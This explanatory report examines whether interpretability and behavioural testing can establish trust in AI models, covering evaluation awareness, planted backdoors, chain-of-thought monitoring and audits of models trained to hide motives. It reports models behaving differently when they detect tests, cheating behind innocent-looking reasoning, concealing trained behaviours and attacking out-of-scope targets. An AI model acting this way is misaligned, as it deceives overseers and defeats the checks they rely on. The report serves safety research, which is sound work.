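Suppose each test has a probability *q* of exposing bad behaviour. If *q* is 1 in 100,000, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, however common that behaviour is in real use. Running many more tests would make a miss unlikely. But if the model recognises every test, *q* is zero and more tests won't help.

Researchers have deliberately trained models with hidden triggers of this kind, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that even subtle differences between tests and real use could trigger a model to switch policies, and that the same test results can fit several policies that behave very differently in other situations.

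Amodei considers deceit the clearest case. He compares testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, since how they answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it.

This shows that a dangerous model can have a clean test record, but it doesn't show that such a record is worthless. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* accepts that good behaviour in tests is probabilistic evidence of good behaviour in use, provided the model acts similarly in both. The second premise therefore depends on how well a particular model can tell tests from real use, which developers have begun to measure.

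### Whether internal processes are harder to fake

Training mostly rewards a model for its outputs, so a model may learn to write as though it were well behaved when it isn't. Training doesn't directly reward the model for hiding this in its activations. For this reason, Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples developers hold back from training so they can check a model fairly.

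If developers train a model until a scan no longer finds deceit, they may have removed it or taught the model to represent it in a way the scan misses. Amodei therefore warns against training directly on interpretability results. He also advises against consulting them too often while adjusting a model's training, because each use leaks a little information about the test. Internal evidence is harder to fake only if developers follow this advice, and they will be under pressure to ignore it when a scan shows a fault shortly before a launch.

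Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founding figure of mechanistic interpretability, once believed that only interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards. He rejected this view in May 2025 in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He called the usual reasoning an "isolated demand for rigor" because its supporters hold behavioural methods to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability. He agreed that outputs are unreliable evidence of a deceptive model's aims. But the best interpretability tools also make errors, and they can mislead researchers even when the model isn't hiding anything. Nanda later added a correction acknowledging that the claim he set out to refute was stronger than anything Amodei had explicitly said.

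Some replies to Nanda defended a distinction between test results and evidence from a model's internals. One commenter observed that if a safe model and a dangerous model give the same results on every test, no analysis of those results can tell them apart. An evaluator who can also see the internals does have more information, but it is useful only if the evaluator can interpret it. The commenter left open whether interpretability faces equally serious barriers.

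Another commenter thought Nanda was too optimistic about simply questioning a model. Questioning had worked well in research, the commenter argued, but on models whose developers had put little effort into polishing the answers. Companies work much harder to make a commercial chatbot sound friendly, so its internals may be more reliable evidence than its outputs. Someone replied that researchers in AI control, who try to keep people safe even from a misaligned model, already assume that questioning will fail and rely mostly on what the model cannot do.

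The commenters also disagreed about how much understanding would be enough. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, existing explanations covered only tiny parts of models and accounted for only 20–50% of those parts. A third, drawing on experience in neuroscience, doubted that easy access to a network's internals would overcome the basic difficulties of understanding a brain-like system.

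A more modest hope is that detectors will work without a full understanding of the model. One commenter cited a detector of strategic deception, built by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, that was reportedly 95–99% accurate. The detector used probes, which are small classifiers that each detect one property from a model's activations. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs and new generations of models.

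Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a blog post from Stanford, is more hopeful. It compares people who doubt that AI needs causal theories to structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind shear, and argues that such theories always lead to transformative techniques eventually. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not make today's readings of models' internals reliable.

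Nanda's objection succeeds against the idea that internal evidence is reliable because it is hard to fake. Internal evidence can still be valuable because it fails for different reasons than behavioural tests do. Suppose behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in five and an inspection misses half of all dangerous models. If their errors are unrelated, the two together miss only one in ten. If the inspection misses every model that the tests miss, the two together still miss one in five.

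### Whether other evidence could be enough

Even if internal processes are harder to fake than behaviour, trust may not require internal evidence. Behavioural tests might become good enough, or people might learn what they need from a model's written reasoning.

Testers can improve a test by making it more like real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company did this for a model it released in September. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, kept each earlier conversation as it was, and had the new model produce the next turn. Another AI model simulated the responses of any software tools the new model used. To check the realism, OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated records. The judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

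OpenAI counted actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at this level or above, against 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are much better evidence than a score on an ethics quiz, because they come from the kind of work the model would do. The evidence is still incomplete, because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test more often than Sol's did. Apollo, which also tested Astra, found so much evaluation awareness in a short testing period that it did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

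Evaluation awareness makes bad results ambiguous too. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not say how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do outside a test.

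Reading a model's written reasoning is an obvious way to investigate this kind of question. OpenAI's simulation already depended on it, because the monitor judged misbehaviour partly by reading the model's chain of thought. This evidence is attractive because it is mostly in ordinary language and another AI model can check it at scale. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) report OpenAI's assessment that such monitoring would probably have caught its agents during the Hugging Face incident if it had been running.

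Davies and Bearman argue that written reasoning can work as safety evidence only if five conditions hold. The model must write its reasoning down and need to do so for complex tasks. People must be able to read the reasoning, and it must reflect the computation the model actually performed. A monitor must be able to use it to catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it would by watching the model's actions alone.

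The hardest of these to check is whether the text reflects the computation. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Researchers test for this by planting a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Writing may also help the model calculate even though the words do not describe the calculation. Researchers can test for this by altering the text and checking whether performance suffers as expected. A model could also hide information in its exact choice of words. If so, rewording the text while keeping its apparent meaning should make the model do worse. No single test catches all of these problems.

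*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models struggled to evade monitors on tasks they could not do without writing out their reasoning. But its own work on school mathematics suggests that a model can need its written reasoning and still write down a wrong derivation. It also recounts an experiment in which researchers penalised models for bad reasoning during training. The models continued to cheat but wrote innocent-looking reasoning, so training on written evidence can spoil it, as Amodei fears could happen with internal evidence.

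Written reasoning also became less useful for monitoring during 2026. OpenAI reported a substantial fall in how well monitors could detect Astra's misbehaviour from its chain of thought. Astra tended to write less, sometimes almost nothing, and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. It also had more control over its reasoning. When OpenAI told models to follow rules while they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or word-pieces) long. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind called the monitoring of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", though its reasoning remained legible and informative.

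The decline is only partial. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, so misbehaviour that takes a lot of thought should still leave traces in its reasoning. In one set of sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with access to both actions and reasoning caught nearly every attempt.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI still released Astra because its tests indicated that the model respected security and safety restrictions more often than its predecessor did. That comparison is reasonable, but it relies on behavioural tests. Models' awareness of being evaluated was making those tests harder to interpret, and weaker written reasoning was making misbehaviour harder to detect.

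This strengthens the case for internal evidence but doesn't show that it can fill the gap. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared internal analysis with monitoring in three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In a study of reasoning about security flaws, researchers found internal patterns that influenced the models' answers, yet a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common result, even when it was given the correct answers. In a second study, a hint from an authority sometimes changed a model's answer. The monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism. Someone who insisted on internal evidence in the second study would have missed monitoring that worked.

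Barez and colleagues think that mechanistic evidence is most necessary for finding intentions that do not show in a model's outputs, verifying that a capability is absent, and providing guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. They regard it as a complement to behavioural testing, partly because it takes so much computing power and researchers' time. They also report that researchers disagree about how much understanding is worth pursuing. Pragmatic researchers want measures that help now and do not require a complete account of the model, while ambitious ones hold that only full understanding can rule out hidden failures.

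This split makes the fourth premise harder to defend. If the ambitious researchers are right, trust requires an understanding that nobody yet has of any leading model. If a partial look inside is enough, defenders of the premise must explain why it is indispensable when equally partial evidence from tests and written reasoning is not. Their best answer is that a model capable of deceiving its testers might corrupt all the external evidence at once. This is a strong argument for internal evidence about highly capable agents, but a weak one for internal evidence about a program that reads X-rays.

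### Which uses should wait

The final premise is hard to assess without a definition of "high-stakes". Amodei mentions financial and safety-critical settings, where he says organisations already avoid these models because a few mistakes could be very harmful. Wiblin adds the autonomous operation of military equipment. In these examples, the stakes depend on the use, so a regulator could in principle list the uses that must wait and allow the rest.

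The country of geniuses does not fit on such a list, because its danger would come from what the systems could do in almost any setting. GPT-6 Astra raises the same problem on a smaller scale. It was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A customer may want it only for help with a spreadsheet, but the same model could do great damage if it were misaligned or misused.

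Scale can also turn a low-stakes use into a high-stakes one. A reviewer who looked at coding tasks one at a time would probably not call any of them high-stakes. But Astra had 34 flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, or about 0.063%, and at that rate a million similar tasks a day would produce about 630 seriously objectionable actions. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI cautions that the simulation does not directly measure safety outside the company.

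A broad definition would hold back nearly every leading model, and a narrow one would leave most releases unaffected. Amodei's emphasis on autonomy is the most useful guide in his essay. A system deserves more caution if it can take severe or irreversible actions before anyone can stop it, whatever its official purpose.

The wait could also be long. If Amodei's forecasts are right, the "country of geniuses" will arrive in 2026 or 2027 and a dependable scan between 2030 and 2035, a gap of three to nine years. Anthropic set an earlier goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Amodei thought export controls on chips could provide extra time, but he hoped for only a year or two, and he doubted that companies would slow down given how much money is at stake.

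People can also use a system without waiting until they trust it, if they restrict what it can do. One commenter on Nanda's post wanted methods for safely deploying even a model that its developers know is scheming against them, and saw no obvious way for interpretability to help with that.

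## How interpretability tools read a model

How long people would have to wait depends partly on what researchers can already learn from a model's internals. In 2026, researchers rely mostly on four kinds of tool: probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and natural language autoencoders. Each starts from the model's activations, usually the list *h* for one word-piece at one layer. In a large model, *h* has thousands of entries, and the tools differ in how they turn it into something a person can use.

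### Probes

A probe answers one question about *h*, such as whether the text is in French. Researchers run the model on examples they have already labelled, record *h* for each, and train a small classifier to predict the label. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total *s* into a probability. If *h* had only three entries, the formula would be

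s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + b

P(French) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose training produced the weights 1.5, −0.5 and 1, with *b* = −1. For the activations 2, 1 and 0.5, the total is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2, and the probe gives an 88% probability that the text is French. If the first activation were 0 instead of 2, the total would be −1 and the probability 27%.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. If the later layers don't use the first activation, changing it from 2 to 0 would reverse the probe's result, but the model would write the same reply. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. When researchers erase the probe's pattern to test whether the model uses it, they also need to check that erasing a random pattern has less effect.

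A probe can also detect the wrong thing. If all the French examples in its training set are recipes, it may have learned to detect food. A more elaborate probe, with layers of its own, might memorise its examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, the difference is only 5 points, so the high score is weak evidence about the model. If it scores 55% on random labels, the 40-point difference is much better evidence.

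Probes use very little compute. The one above needs one multiplication per activation, while the model does billions of calculations for each word-piece, so a developer can run many probes on everything a model writes. Probes can also detect things that training fails to remove. In follow-up work on the models with planted triggers, simple probes predicted with an AUC above 0.99 whether the trigger had gone off.

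The main drawback of probes is that researchers have to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. This is easy if they are looking for French text, but hard if they are looking for deceit. They can instruct a model to lie and record its activations, but a probe trained on those activations may not detect lies the model tells without being told to.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who don't know which concepts to look for in *h* need a tool that lists them. Examining one unit at a time doesn't work, because most units respond to a mix of unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has units, but any one passage involves only a few of them. The model can therefore give each concept its own direction, a pattern across many units, and let the directions overlap.

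A model with two units could represent three concepts as different directions: dogs as (1, 0), taxes as (0, 1) and Paris as (0.6, 0.8). The first unit would respond to both dogs and Paris, and the second to both taxes and Paris, so neither unit would have a clear meaning.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder converts *h* into a list *f* of strengths, one for each feature in a dictionary that is usually much longer than *h*. Its decoder then rebuilds *h* from those strengths:

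f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU is the rule that turns negative results into zero, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of learned weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are learned constants, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. Training reduces the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of features, so the network learns to represent each activation with only a few, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the example, the activation (0.6, 0.8) could be encoded as Paris at strength 1, or as dogs at 0.6 together with taxes at 0.8. Both reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 1.4λ for the second, so the autoencoder encodes it as Paris.

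This preference for short explanations is reasonable, but it can lead to the wrong explanation. The autoencoder would report Paris even if the passage were about a dog owner's tax bill.

The features come without names, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. The label is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by turning the feature up or down while the model runs. Amodei writes that when Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes about, but weaker evidence that the label covers everything the feature does.

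Researchers scaled the method up quickly. In October 2023 Anthropic published features from a one-layer transformer. The next year its researchers found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

A bigger dictionary would not solve every problem. Barez and colleagues list several faults in the dictionaries researchers already have. Some features are dead, meaning they never activate. Others duplicate each other, or split one concept into many narrow ones. In feature absorption, a general feature does not activate in cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for European cities might not activate on "Paris" because the dictionary has a separate feature for Paris. Someone who used the general feature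 to flag European cities would not know that it had missed one. The dictionary can also change when researchers retrain it from a different random start, which makes it hard to argue that its entries are the model's own concepts.

### Circuit tracing

A list of features shows which concepts are active but not how the model gets from one to another. Circuit tracing maps those steps for a single prompt. Anthropic's researchers used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answers Austin. It might have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital.

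To find out, the researchers first train transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the activation it received, it imitates a step of the model's calculation. In the update rule for a transformer, it stands in for *M*, the step that transforms the list at each position separately. The researchers then run the prompt, record which features are active, and hold fixed the attention step's choices about where to move information. With those choices fixed, the input to any feature is a simple sum:

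input to feature j = Σᵢ (strength of feature i × weight from i to j) + remainder.

The remainder is everything the transcoders did not reproduce. The researchers remove the weak contributions and group similar features to produce a diagram of what influenced what.

In the Dallas diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features promote "Austin". The diagram also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised association alongside the two-step route.

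So far this is only a hypothesis, because the diagram describes a readable stand-in for the model. To test it, the researchers went back to the original model, suppressed the features for Texas and put features for California in their place. They left the prompt unchanged, and the model answered Sacramento. If the model had not been using the Texas features, the swap should not have produced the capital of California. A probe for Texas could have shown that the concept was present, but not that the answer depended on it.

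This is the strongest kind of claim any of the four tools supports, and also the narrowest, because it concerns one prompt. The model might handle a similar question about Canada differently. The unexplained remainder may include steps that matter. Because the researchers hold the attention choices fixed, the diagram also does not explain why the model moved a particular piece of information to a particular place. The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only a few dozen words.

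### Natural language autoencoders

The first three tools produce scores, features and diagrams that someone still has to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool that writes its results in English. The tool starts with three copies of the model. One remains unchanged and supplies the activation *h*. The second, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The third, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of *h*.

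Nobody has a correct description of *h* to compare the text with. The researchers therefore reward the verbaliser according to how close the reconstruction *ĥ* comes to the original:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖².

In the open-weight versions, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to get better at turning text back into activations.

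Two networks trained this way could develop a code that people can't read. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both networks on summaries of ordinary text and by penalising descriptions that drifted too far from readable language. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries after being asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage, so the verbaliser may have picked up some of Opus 4.5's assumptions. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

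They measure quality by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation).

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The preliminary training typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Even at 0.8, the description misses a fifth of the variation.

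The descriptions carry a lot of useful information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. They gave the descriptions to a second language model that could not see the original text. The second model picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time, and answered questions about matters such as topic, sentiment and grammar with 79% to 86% accuracy.

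Depending on the model, the original text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the same descriptions. One passage gave a performer's real name, but the description gave three wrong ones. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows a description that quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which never appeared in the text.

These percentages should be read with caution because Lek and colleagues checked the claims against the text, while the descriptions are supposed to be about the activation. A description saying that the model expects a quotation next could be correct and still count as unsupported. This does not explain invented names. The mismatch is also a limitation, since the claims that matter most for safety are about what a model is thinking, and nobody can check those against the text.

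A description can be useful and mostly false because the reward depends only on recovering *h*. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence may contain enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Suppose the verbaliser mentions the same Korean king whenever the text concerns the Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor can learn that the king indicates the dynasty and recover *h* well, even if he never appears in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar errors in descriptions that were right about the theme but wrong about the details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately instead of treating a good reconstruction as evidence for the whole description.

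More training may not reduce false claims in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected that it would, because deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open-weight models and combined unsupported claims and writing faults into one index. The index rose along with reconstruction quality, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

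Lek and colleagues also found that the reward can fail to credit an informative description. If *h* is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, a description that narrows this to "east or west" is informative, but it doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess, because the average of east and west is the same as the average of all four. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for narrowing the range of possible activations. It kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims, though it can still reward false claims.

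Another worry is that the verbaliser might infer roughly what the text said and comment on it as any reader could, without revealing anything about the model's own processing. Researchers can investigate this using models that have a secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Verbalisers trained on the models before they had the secret still named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbaliser the difference between the altered and original models' activations, and recovered the secret word in most cases. These results are encouraging, but they don't settle the worry, because a good reader might also guess "moon" from enough hints.

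Editing a description gives more direct evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to change the rabbit to a mouse and carrots to cheese, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the edit steered the model to a new rhyme, usually "mouse" or "house", so the description had captured, if imperfectly, something the model was using.

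Natural language autoencoders take a lot of computation to train and run. Most of the training for one on Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbaliser then writes about 500 word-pieces for every activation it reads, or about 5 million for a transcript of 10,000 word-pieces, so auditors read only selected parts. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur at several positions and try to confirm what they find by other methods. Some information in the activations may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might be unable to describe the trigger for a planted behaviour even if a probe could detect that trigger.

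### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper way to get words out of activations appeared in July 2026. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates which words an activation inclines the model to say, either immediately or later. It relies on the fact that a small change to *h* alters the model's final activations, at the current position and at every later one. The researchers calculate these effects for a thousand prompts and average them into a single table, *J*:

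J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

Here *W* is the table the model uses to convert its final activations into scores for words, "norm" is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts separates the model's general readiness to mention a concept from the way one prompt uses it.

Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a guide on a website for exploring models' internals, gives the example of asking a model how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The model can answer "eight" without writing "spider", and researchers use the lens to look for the missing word in the model's intermediate layers. They can also swap the strengths of two words within an activation and see whether the answer changes. This tests cause and effect, much as the Texas swap did.

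The lens outputs a ranked list of single word-pieces, so its readings can be ambiguous. Barez and colleagues point out that "photo" might come from "photoperiodism" or from many other words. The lens also works only in the middle of the network, roughly from 38% to 92% of the way through in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, cautions that the space the lens describes at best approximates the one in which the model thinks. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts activations into clusters and discards those that give poor readings, and in their tests it found hidden intermediate steps more reliably. Either version reduces to one table per layer, so it needs little computation. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis on the forum LessWrong,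 running the lens while a model writes adds almost no computation if the list of words to watch for is short.

| Tool | Cost | Detail | Strength of claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Very low to run, but needs labelled examples | One property chosen in advance | The activations contain the information; the model may not use it |
| Sparse autoencoder | High to train, low to run | Up to millions of features, with gaps | A feature is active; changing it can show that it affects the output |
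| Circuit tracing | High to set up, then hours of work per prompt | The steps behind one answer | Strong for that answer once interventions confirm the steps |
| Natural language autoencoder | High to train and high to run | A paragraph on each activation | The text helps identify the activation; each statement needs checking |
| Jacobian lens | Low | A ranked list of single word-pieces | The activation inclines the model towards these words; swaps can test their role |

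Tools that use few resources can monitor everything a model does, while those that use more are suited to investigating something that already looks suspicious. An auditor might read a few descriptions from a natural language autoencoder to form a hypothesis, then test it by tracing a circuit or altering a feature.

### Complete or partial understanding

No combination of these tools yet gives a full account of a large model, and researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for one. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could try to solve directly, with experiments to measure its progress. Earlier that year, the team had reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, where simple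 probes did better.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet as a model for this approach. The researchers wanted to know how the model would behave if it did not think it was in a test. One simple technique is to record average activations for prompts that describe a test and for matching prompts that don't, and to call the difference *v*. Subtracting some multiple of *v* while the model runs,

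new h = h − αv,

makes it less likely to treat the situation as a test. Nanda noted that simple steering of this sort had worked better than more complex methods. It also worked without anyone knowing how the model recognises a test in the first place.

Pragmatic researchers choose tasks on today's models that resemble the problems they expect from future ones. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams, who did not know the goal, to find it. The researchers could then directly compare the teams' methods, including those that don't examine the model's internals, which pragmatists are happy to use if they work better. Such tasks give quick and reliable feedback, which interpretability has often lacked. But a hidden goal that researchers planted may be much easier to find than one that a more capable model developed on its own in training.

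Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that the field should keep pursuing a full understanding of models, because only that could rule out hidden failures. As Barez and colleagues summarise the proposal, Gao wants to judge progress by two demanding tests. The first is whether an explanation of a feature lets someone predict when the feature will activate. The second is whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, so that the model performs just as well when researchers scramble everything the circuit supposedly doesn't need. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of complete coverage, and proposes starting with looser versions of these tests and tightening them as methods improve.

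Some researchers would rather train models that are easier to interpret than untangle existing ones. In weight-sparse training, for example, developers force most of a network's connections to be zero so that the circuits for a task are small enough to read. Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether designs like this can lead to complete understanding. These designs also don't explain the models that companies have already released.

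The ambitious view attracted new attention in late 2026. Goodfire, a start-up that wants to engineer advanced AI systems using knowledge of their internals, set out its hopes in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that Goodfire's Nick Cammarata published a 26,000-word post in October arguing that neural networks may be easier to read than people thought, and that the post drew both praise and scepticism. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership.

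But Anthropic, which had done more than any other company to promote complete interpretability, was moving away from it. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gave priority to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was concern that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring them. Another was the need to find out why models had misbehaved in real incidents.

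This decision is about timing and does not refute Gao. The team still does basic research on how models think, but the company has to decide what to release long before anyone is likely to understand models completely.

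## What inspecting models before release has shown

These release decisions depend on how much a partial inspection can find. Researchers have tested their tools on models in which they planted flaws, so they know what the tools should find. Anthropic has also used the tools on its own models before release, where nobody knows in advance what there is to find and each finding needs support from other evidence.

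### Finding a planted flaw

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden motive and challenged auditors to find it. They trained the model on invented documents about a fictional academic paper, supposedly from Oxford, which claimed that all reward models (programs that score a language model's answers during training) share 52 biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that some of the biases were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, auditors had to find the motive behind this behavior, which was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly, and not just notice individual biases.

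Interpretability tools helped in the early audits, but mostly by letting auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it, as Anthropic later explained. In a follow-up by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, AI agents did the auditing. They could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the planted documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. The autoencoder may have done little more than help the agents search for text that described the flaw. A developer could still use it that way, but a flaw that arises by accident may not come with documents that describe it.

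In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with a natural language autoencoder trained only on generic text. Their auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no access to the flawed model's training data. It found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in under 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations, and found the habit labelled there as a known reward-model bias.

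This is good evidence that the activations contained the secret and that an agent could read it from them. But the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, and it had help that auditors of an unfamiliar model would lack. The researchers took activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not the motive. The tool also didn't help when agents could search just the early training data, because they found the planted documents almost immediately.

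*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test than a single planted flaw. It includes 56 models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some models learned the behaviour from examples and others from documents describing it, and all were trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best result, 58.0%, came from a tool that does not use the model's internals. In this tool, a second language model writes many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text.

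Internal tools raised the agents' success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from examples. One internal method, steering the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce accurate clues without helping, because agents used the tools too little, could not separate clues from noise, or failed to turn a clue into a hypothesis. A better auditor might therefore have more success with the same tools.

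Scores on these benchmarks also depend on how readily a model's outputs reveal its planted behavior. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of 163 models with biased clinical reasoning, reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model's outputs stated its bias and how well an auditor performed without tools for inspecting its internals.

 

*Pando* (2026) compares prompting with methods that inspect a model's internals, using models that explain their behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting worked at least as well as every internal method. Some internal methods helped when the explanations were missing or false, which is the situation an auditor would face with a deceptive model.

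### Explaining behaviour nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools for inspecting models' internals on odd behaviour that nobody had planted in the models. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts.

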